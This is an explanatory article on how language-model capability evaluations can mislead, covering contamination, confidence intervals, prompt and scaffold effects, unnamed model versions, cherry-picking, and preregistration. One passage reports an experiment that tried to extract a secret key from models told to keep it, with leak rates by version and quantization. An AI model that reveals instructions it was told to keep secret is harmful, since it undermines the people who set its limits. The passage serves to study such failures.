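# Pitfalls in evaluating what language models can do: preregistration, changed inputs and overconfident claims

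## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what does its score claim?

A capability evaluation is a test whose result people use as evidence of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies publish these results when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and regulators increasingly ask for them. In most of these tests, the model answers a set of questions, a program marks the answers, and the score is the share marked correct. People usually draw broader conclusions from the score, and each conclusion rests on assumptions that the score alone cannot establish.

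An invented example shows how this happens. An evaluator gives a language model 100 word problems of the kind found in school textbooks, such as "Ana has 12 apples, gives away a third of them and buys 5 more; how many does she have?" The model answers 82 correctly. Four claims follow, each broader than the one before:

- The model solved these 82 problems.
- It solves about 82% of such problems.
- It can do school mathematics.
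- AI can reason.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model is a program that continues text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of such a model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Other software turns these scores into probabilities and picks the next token, often partly at random. This process repeats until the answer is complete. The input text, called the prompt, here contains one word problem and perhaps an instruction to end with a single number.

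Developers often add a scaffold to a model. This is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps, so it can run a calculation, read the result and continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, uses two OpenAI products to illustrate the difference between a model and a finished system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

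A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) with a rule for scoring them. For word problems, each item has a reference answer, which a marking program compares with the final number in the model's reply. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so 82 ones and 18 zeros average to 0.82. That score applies to a particular configuration: the model version, prompt wording, sampling settings, whether the model wrote out its reasoning first, the scaffold and the scoring rule.

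### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no stand on whether models are agents. Under this definition, a capability extends to problems nobody has yet given the model, so a test can only sample it.

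A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast in much the same words. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, although both may be able to calculate the averages. The same paper describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age. Its allocations are poor because of this bias, and more skill would not fix them.

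A single score mixes the two. Suppose that in 5 of the 18 failures the model declined to give a number because it treated the wording as ambiguous. The marking program gives those replies 0, as it does for bad arithmetic, so the score understates what the model can do.

### Contamination and memorisation

Developers train models on text from across the internet, where many benchmarks are also posted. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Benchmark files end up in the bulk training text, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems with solutions, later training sets include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. Paraphrased and translated items also count, so a filter for exact copies will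 miss some contamination.

Memorisation is answering by recalling an item seen in training instead of working out the answer. GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, has an item containing the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) proposes checking for memorisation by giving a model only the words "Jerica is" and seeing how it continues. If the model completes the sentence exactly, the item was very likely in its training data.

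That check shows that a model has stored the text, but not that it uses the text during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately put test items into training data. One group distinguished storing the items from exploiting them to raise a score, and found that exploitation increased with model size and with the number of times the items were repeated.

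Such leaks affect recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first, bulk stage of training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction is harsh, because a model that has memorized a problem may also be able to solve it. Still, the change in ranking means that comparisons between models can depend on which ones had seen the test.

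### What each claim adds

Even the claim that the model solved these 82 problems assumes that the reference answers are right and that the marking program read the replies correctly. The claim describes only one run in one configuration. Because token selection is partly random, a second run might produce 80 or 85 correct answers.

The claim that a model "solves about 82% of such problems" covers problems that were not in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The estimate may be 82% for both, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the model could have scored higher or lower on a different sample of questions. The usual formula for the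 standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For 82 correct out of 100, this gives a standard error of just under 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 90%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there isn't enough evidence to tell which is better on similar questions in general.

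The interval is reliable only if the 100 problems are like a random draw from the problems the claim is about and the model had not seen them before. Suppose 30 of them had leaked and the model recalled all 30 answers. Then it worked out 52 of the other 70, or 74%, which is a better estimate of how it would do on new problems.

*It can do school mathematics.* This claim moves from a type of question to an ability. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a made-up word that applies to emeralds examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to emeralds first examined later if they are blue. The evidence so far fits both words equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

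Success on a test can also fit rival descriptions. The 82 correct answers fit "can do school mathematics", but they fit "can turn a short story with a few numbers into a sum" and "recognises common types of textbook question" equally well. Only the first description implies that the model can write a geometry proof. Another thousand word problems from the same textbooks might not show which description is right. Claiming that the model can do school mathematics therefore assumes that word problems fairly represent the rest of the subject. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

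The claim "AI can reason" generalizes from one model in one configuration to AI as a whole, and from school mathematics to reasoning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to such claims a principle from educational testing, that more abstract and complex conclusions have to meet stronger conditions. Reynolds's main point is that supporting each step of an argument separately does not automatically support the whole argument, because the conclusion of one study may not be the premise that the next one needs. For example, one study might show that a model solves school word problems, and another that pupils who are good at mathematics also reason well about history. Both may be sound, but the second is about pupils, so together they establish nothing about how the model reasons.

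### A score is an inference

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that even before making any of these extensions, an evaluator who treats a score as evidence of capability must have a theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators leave that theory unstated. They note that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, unlike an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Everyone knows that such an algorithm should find the disease when it is present and avoid false alarms, and the right way to score it follows from that.

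A plain average counts every question equally and relies on what psychologists call classical test theory. This theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Item response theory, which underlies many modern adaptive exams, instead estimates a hidden ability θ. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where b is the item's difficulty, a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two models with 82 correct answers can receive different ability estimates if the items they miss have different values of a.

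Another option, the cognitive diagnostic model, breaks ability down into skills. Jo and Wilson's example is 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with all the required skills still fails with some "slip" probability, and one who lacks a skill still succeeds with some "guess" probability. In the invented test, suppose that 80 problems need only skills the model has, while the other 20 also need percentages, which it has not mastered. With a slip probability of 5% and a guess probability of 30%, the expected score is 76 correct answers from the 80 and 6 from the 20, or 82 in all. The plain average suggests that the model is fairly good at everything, and a teacher would act on that quite differently than on a skills analysis showing a specific gap in percentages.

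Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. The theories that divide ability into skills gave different estimates of social reasoning. In one of them, poor results on a movie-recommendation task could only lower the estimate of that skill. Another also included world knowledge, attributed many of the errors to gaps in it, and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers.

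They also question whether theories built for people suit language models at all. These theories treat errors as noise, but a model's errors can depend systematically on how a question is worded, and a benchmark normally contains one wording of each question. When Jo and Wilson averaged over 20 rewordings per question, the small models' accuracy on a task was up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than on the original questions. The differences were generally smaller for two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

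Jo and Wilson propose publishing results with an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what skills or other structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. They do not favor any one theory. They also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are quick and simple, and reply that even a quick tool involves assumptions about what counts as noise. The objection seems fair for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version scores higher than the last, but it does not justify using the same score to claim that a model can do school mathematics.

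### Numbers that resemble measurements

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They regard capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and we measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Similarly, we measure a capability by how success changes as a task becomes more demanding, and a propensity by how behaviour changes with incentives.

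Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five of the eight react, so the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would set off more indicators, so the figure does track heat, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available and has no meaning outside the range they cover. They argue that benchmark scores are likewise "numbers that resemble measurements" without the theory needed to make them measurements. It is often unclear whether a score describes the capability of the model alone or of the model together with its filters and tools. The scores also cannot extend to tasks that are too hard for people to mark or too dangerous to test.

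The criticism also applies to item response theory when evaluators estimate difficulty purely from which models fail. Adding stronger models to the comparison, or removing weaker ones, then shifts every model's estimate, although no model's abilities have changed. This conflicts with Jo and Wilson's view that item response theory is one reasonable choice among several.

Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps instead:

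1. Specify exactly which system is under test.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of a task make it hard.
3. Measure those features before testing, without looking at how any model performs.
4. Vary them systematically and record how the probability of success changes.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve, or a number taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model succeeds reliably.

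Suppose the score of 82 came from a test with 40 short problems (all solved), 40 medium ones (34 solved) and 20 long ones (8 solved). The model's success rates are then 100%, 85% and 40%. With the same success rates, its expected score on a test with 20 short, 40 medium and 40 long problems would be 70. The 12-point drop comes entirely from the examiner's choice of problems.

The proposal is weakest at its second step, because nobody yet has a good theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model, as Voudouris and colleagues admit. Human judgement may be a poor substitute. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator could already fill in an Evaluation Card for an existing benchmark. The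 dispositional approach would tell people more about problems outside the test, but it needs a good deal of research first.

### Where errors can enter

Errors in the first claim are mostly clerical, such as a wrong reference answer, a marking program that cannot parse "thirteen", or an unreported calculator. The second claim, that the model solves 82% of such problems, can also be wrong because items leaked, the questions were chosen for convenience and are unrepresentative, or the sample is too small for the comparison. With the third claim, about school mathematics, evaluators can mistake a shortcut that works only on textbook questions for the whole ability, or a habit of declining to answer for a lack of ability. The fourth claim, "AI can reason", extends the result to models and tasks that nobody tested. None of the four is a measure of risk, which also depends on who uses a model and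 for what. The same errors can make claims too pessimistic. A critic who takes the 18 failures as proof that AI cannot reason relies on the same assumptions about the questions, the ability and the other models.

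## How far can a score move while the model stays the same?

The model that solved 82 of the 100 word problems in the invented test could easily have scored 78 or 86 on another test of the same kind. Some of this variation is chance, and statistical formulas give its likely size. The rest comes from the evaluator, who chooses the prompt, the scaffold and the scoring rule, and later decides which results to publish. The effect of these choices is harder to estimate because readers usually see only the ones behind the published results.

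### The standard error of one score

When each item is marked 1 or 0, the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95 correct answers out of 100, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from about 90.7% to 99.3%. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

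Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula by treating the items as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve even if the individual results don't. A short test may have too few results for this to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this by generating artificial test results from true accuracies picked at random between 0 and 100%, then counting how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

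The usual formula fails most clearly at extreme scores. If a model gets all 20 items of a test right, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 items can't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 95 out of 100 it runs from about 89% to 98%, and for 82 out of 100 from about 73% to 88%, which is only about a point lower at each end than the usual formula gives.

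The correction therefore matters most for short tests and for scores near 0 or 100%. Many tests of the strongest models are short, because hard items with reliable answers are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. They agree with Miller that the simple formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items. But they argue against using it by default, because nobody can say in advance how many items are enough and the better intervals take only a line or two of code.

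### Asking the same question again

Evaluators often run a test several times and average the results. Miller's analysis shows what this can and cannot fix. Let xᵢ be the share of correct answers the model would give to item i in the long run. A single answer scores 0 or 1, so it differs from xᵢ by a random amount. If the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

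(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here Var(x) is the variation in xᵢ from item to item, and E[σ²] is the average randomness of the answers to a single item. Collecting more answers per item reduces only the effect of that randomness, while adding more items reduces the effect of both.

In Miller's example, the xᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 100 items and one answer per item, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Four answers per item reduce it to 3.5 points. More answers cannot reduce it below 2.9 points, because the test still contains the same 100 items.

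An evaluator who collects ten answers to each of 100 items therefore does not have 1,000 independent results. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points in this example, half the correct figure of 3.2. To get the correct figure, the evaluator averages the ten answers to each item and then computes the standard error from the 100 averages.

Which variance to count also depends on the claim. The full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but it gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty there. Keller and colleagues also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each language model's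 ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

The same regression separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models solved word problems about small tables of data, and in the other they judged whether an argument was logically valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to the next. An evaluator with a fixed budget would gain more from extra questions on the table task and from repeated answers on the logic task.

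Some evaluators remove randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against doing this just to get a steadier score, because it can change the average. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to 1 across the items of a true-or-false test, it scores 67% on average with ordinary sampling. At temperature zero, it gets every item where that chance is above one half right and the rest wrong, so the same model scores 75%, a rise of 8 points.

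### Items that belong together

The simple formula also treats every item as a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all the questions about it wrong.

Suppose a test of 100 questions consists of 20 passages with five questions each. In the extreme case, the model gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, so the test contains only 20 independent results. The standard error of a score of 82% is then 8.6 percentage points instead of 3.8. Real tests fall between these figures. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same group, such as a passage, the method takes each score's difference from the overall average and multiplies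 the two differences. It then adds these products to the variance, so the error grows when the scores in a group rise and fall together.

Adjusting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the error almost doubled, while on another reading test it grew by only a tenth. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula underestimates the error when there are few groups. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

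### Comparing two models item by item

People usually want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose model A scores 82% and model B 76% on the same 200 items. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.1 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 14 points, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the models are equally good.

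This calculation does not account for both models answering the same items. Suppose both got the same 144 items right and the same 28 wrong, while A alone solved 20 and B alone solved 8. The 172 items on which they agree favour neither model. The standard error of the 200 per-item differences is 2.6 points, so the interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points, which favours A even though the scores are unchanged.

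Miller calls this gain "free" because the evaluator already has the data. The gain depends on the two models tending to score low on the same items, which is common even for unrelated models. Readers cannot do the calculation from two published averages, so he asks evaluators to publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

An evaluator can use the same reasoning before a test to check whether it has enough questions. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 970 questions, under favourable assumptions in which randomness in the models' answers adds no noise. With 198 questions and one noisy answer to each, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect that reliably is about 13 points, or about 7.5 with ten answers to each. GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark that NIST analysed, has exactly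 198 questions, and people often use it to compare models whose scores differ by much less than 13 points.

Official guidance has begun to include such checks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft practices, published for comment, for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this draft. This guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators do a power analysis, the kind of calculation just described, when they choose a benchmark.

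### What the evaluator chooses

None of these formulas covers the choices of the people running the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies, compared the software that evaluators use for GPQA-Diamond and found that nearly every package has its own prompt and default temperature. It also collected figures on how far such differences move a score.

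| What changed | Benchmark and model | Movement of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss | between 74% and 80% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (programming), GPT-5 | up to 11% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15% |
| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's own figure | up to 3% |
| Programming interface | tau-bench (customer service), MiniMax's own figure | 23 percentage points |

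Chance alone could produce the 6-point range across prompts and temperatures on a test of 198 questions. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything, so these results do not show that any prompt was better. On programming tasks, however, Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up the test.

Scores can also differ for reasons outside the evaluator's own software, since many evaluators reach a model through a company that hosts it. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut replies short or returned empty ones, and others refused requests when traffic was heavy. For one model, a host did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so "low", "medium" and "high" reasoning produced the same performance. Epoch AI normally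 fixes such errors before publishing a result, but here it counted requests that still failed after several retries as wrong answers, to show how hosts affect scores. An evaluator who does not check for these errors may mistake a network fault for a weakness of the model.

Leaving out problems can also change a score. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

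Published scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI also compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their own models with results from its own runs, and most agreed closely. That is reassuring for multiple-choice tests with simple setups, but it is much weaker evidence about programming tasks, where a developer can pair its model with the scaffold that suits it best.

Whether evaluators should give every model the same prompt and scaffold depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network's guide says that the scoring must always be the same, but that the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. Evaluators can use identical conditions to compare how models perform under those conditions. To find out the most a model can do, they have to adapt the conditions to it, and each adaptation may raise the score.

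### One name, several models

Sometimes a model changes while its name stays the same. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on detecting hate speech in social media posts. The original publication had named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions from the GPT-4 family on the same data.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of hateful posts found |
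|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 61.5% |

The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is 11.5 points, which Evertz and colleagues round up to 12% in their conference slides. The two newer versions found fewer hateful posts, but a larger share of the posts they flagged were labelled hateful in the dataset. In one case, gpt-4.1 classed a post as insulting but not as hatred of a group. Part of the gap therefore reflects how readily each version labels a post hateful, which is a tendency rather than a skill, and a different prompt might well reduce it. Anyone who reads the accuracy figures as a measure of skill would conclude that GPT-4 had got worse.

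Evertz and colleagues also gave models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. The attempts belong to only 16 types of attack, so the true error is probably larger, but chance couldn't explain the gap even if the error were three times as large.

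Open models have a similar problem. People often shrink them by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against a full-precision copy of the programming model CodeLlama and 70% against a 2-bit version. Even when two copies both used 8 bits, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time against one distributor's copy and 63% against another's.

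Papers often omit these details. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. Fifty-three described the model too vaguely to identify it exactly, another 9 had this problem in part, and none of the 62 mentioned it. A reader who repeats such an experiment and gets a different score cannot tell whether the original result was a fluke or the model was different.

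### Many reasonable ways to run one study

Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions that a researcher can make in more than one defensible way. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the results can steer towards a preferred answer, often without noticing. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that language models make this problem worse. Recruiting people for another version of an experiment takes money and weeks of work, whereas running a model again takes seconds and costs pennies.

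To show how far a score can move, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, a well-established bias in human judgement. People who first consider whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres then give higher estimates of its length than people who first consider 500 kilometres. She combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the suggested number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers. This gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the study. For each version, she computed an index that is positive when the suggested number pulls the estimate towards it, negative when it pushes the estimate away and zero when it has no effect. Values in human studies are typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

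The results ranged from negative values to values above 1. By choosing among them, a researcher could report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. The researcher could even report the effect in three models from different families, which would look like a check on the finding even though it came from searching through thousands of results.

Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring. The range also overstates how much an evaluator's choices can change the result for one model, because there may be real differences among the nine models, and the bias can be stronger for some questions than for others, as it is in people. A cautious researcher would report those differences as findings. But there are still 270 versions of the study for each model, and some of the choices, such as whether to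 drop extreme answers, have nothing to do with the bias.

Vaccaro also lists some 30 choices of this kind. Several of them can change an ordinary benchmark score without any new run of the model:

- **Refusals.** Leaving out the five problems that the model declined to answer in the invented test turns its 82% into 82 of 95, or 86%.
- **Parsing.** An evaluator who reads through the failures and finds correct answers that the marking program misread has good reason to fix the program. The comparison becomes unfair if the evaluator reads only the failures of the favoured model.
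- **The measure of success.** Some benchmarks give credit if any one of several attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 99% of the time.

The computing budget, another choice on the list, takes effect during the run. An evaluator who allows a new method more steps or longer answers than the old one may be measuring the effect of the extra budget.

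### Picking the best result

Reporting only the best-scoring prompt raises the score even when no prompt is better than the others. Suppose an evaluator writes ten equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on its own set of 200 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 65%, roughly 5 points (1.54 × 3.5) above its true accuracy. With two prompts the average excess is 2 points, and with a hundred it is nearly 9. If the evaluator tests the winning prompt on 200 new items, its expected score is 60% again.

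When there is no real difference to find, a significance test at the usual 5% level still gives a "significant" result one time in 20. An evaluator who runs ten independent tests under these conditions has a 40% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Lowering the level to 0.5% for each test brings the overall risk back to about 5%. Readers can make this correction only if they know how many tests the evaluator ran.

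Evaluators usually try all their prompts on the same items, which makes the effect smaller. Miller's split of the variance explains why. If the 200 items happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and the ranking does not change. The luck of which items were chosen can still make the published score too high, but it is just as likely to make it too low. Choosing the best prompt does not add to this error, because the evaluator can select only on differences between the prompts' scores. If every prompt has the same chance of success on any given item, those differences come entirely from the randomness of the answers.

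In Miller's example this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance. Applying the same proportion to the ten prompts reduces the average excess from 5.3 points to about 4.4. If the evaluator also averages four answers to each item, the excess falls to about 2.2. It would disappear if the model answered each item the same way every time under every prompt. In practice, one prompt may suit the geometry problems in the test and another the percentages. The top prompt then scores highest partly because it happens to fit these 200 items, and averaging more answers does not remove that advantage.

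Sharing items lowers the risk of a false alarm in much the same way. If all ten tests use the same data, their errors tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one false alarm is usually below 40%. But a researcher who gets one is more likely to get several, and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

Both calculations start from the number of attempts, which only the evaluator knows. In its guide, the International Network therefore asks evaluators who refine a prompt or scoring rule to record every round, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. Vaccaro wants them to disclose such trials in a plan published before the main experiment.

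## What is fixed in advance when an evaluation is preregistered?

A preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, filed before the results exist. Anyone can later compare it with the published paper. Results that test a claim from the plan are confirmatory, while patterns that the researchers noticed afterwards are exploratory. Many good hypotheses come from exploration, but they need to be tested on results other than the ones that suggested them.

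### From drug trials to language research

Medical journals made registration compulsory for clinical trials because trials with disappointing results often went unpublished, so doctors saw mostly favorable evidence. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register. According to *Surgical trials and trial registers*, the rule applied to trials that began recruiting patients from 1 July 2005. A register entry must include the hypothesis, the treatment and its comparison, the main and secondary outcome measures, and the target number of patients, as *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* explains. Readers can notice if researchers who registered blood pressure as the main outcome report weight loss instead.

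Psychologists took up preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites the best-known check, from 2015, in which 97% of the original studies reported a statistically significant result but only 36% of the repeats did. Planning is harder in psychology than in medicine, where a clinical trial often has a single main outcome, a standard method and a good deal of earlier evidence, as *Preregistration of exploratory research* points out.

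van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, brought the idea to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. When they searched the field's main archive for the term, they found four papers, only two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They drafted lists of questions for different kinds of study. Someone planning an experiment states the hypothesis, the measures, the parameter settings and the reasons for choosing the data. Someone repeating an earlier experiment states what margin of error would count as a successful reproduction. Even an informal analysis of a model's mistakes has its own list, which includes the kinds of mistake the researcher expects to find.

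They also had to decide what "before the data" means when the test questions may have been public for years. They distinguish the questions from the model's output and from human judgements of that output, and they think researchers can usually still preregister when the questions exist, provided that the outputs and scores do not. They also want researchers to state how well they already know the questions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* applies the strictest version of this rule, with a plan filed in March 2026 for models that did not yet exist.

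### Registered reports

Researchers can file an ordinary preregistration without anyone reviewing it. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study takes place. The authors submit an introduction, the hypotheses, the methods and the analysis plan, and reviewers may ask for changes. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", which Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, describe as a commitment to publish whatever the results. The authors then run the study and submit the complete paper.

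The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes after acceptance, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses. The format removes a motive for steering the results, because a null result is as publishable as a positive one. Reviewers can also catch design flaws before the experiment begins. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that accepted registered reports. The review may take longer than some model versions stay available, which makes the format awkward for testing commercial models.

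### What goes into Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro wrote her 2026 template for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. Most of its fields also suit capability tests.

Researchers first identify the model by its exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". For a model accessed through an API, they add the API version and the date of access. For a downloaded model, they give any quantization and the hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a preregistered test of three models, the researchers' software compared the version name returned by each call with the registered one and stopped the run if they differed.

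Researchers specify the exact wording of the prompts in advance, including any background instructions and worked examples. They also specify the sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed, and limits on answer length, time and retries. They cannot control every setting. The physics test's plan called for a temperature of zero, but where a provider did not offer that setting, the researchers recorded what they had requested and accepted the provider's default.

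Retries need a rule because an evaluator who asks again only after a bad answer gives the model extra chances. Refusals and empty replies also need a rule, since the evaluator can leave them out, count them as wrong, ask again, fill in an estimated score or treat them as a separate kind of result. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, shows how much can depend on the choice. The registered plan was to exclude empty replies and average the scores within each scenario. In the main analysis, the researchers instead scored each reply separately and gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a high score for omission. They disclosed the change and also reported the results under the original rule, by which five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Either rule is defensible, because an empty reply gives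 the patient no help but also reveals little about what the model would have left out. Because the plan was registered, readers can tell that the researchers first intended to exclude empty replies.

For each confirmatory analysis, researchers name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance level or the smallest effect that would matter. DeHaven's *A How-To Guide to Improving the Clarity and Continuity of Your Preregistration* (2017) recommends numbering the hypotheses (H1, H2) and their matching analyses (A1, A2), so that a hypothesis without a test is easy to spot. If another model marks the answers, the plan should include that model's version and instructions, and a procedure for cases where markers disagree.

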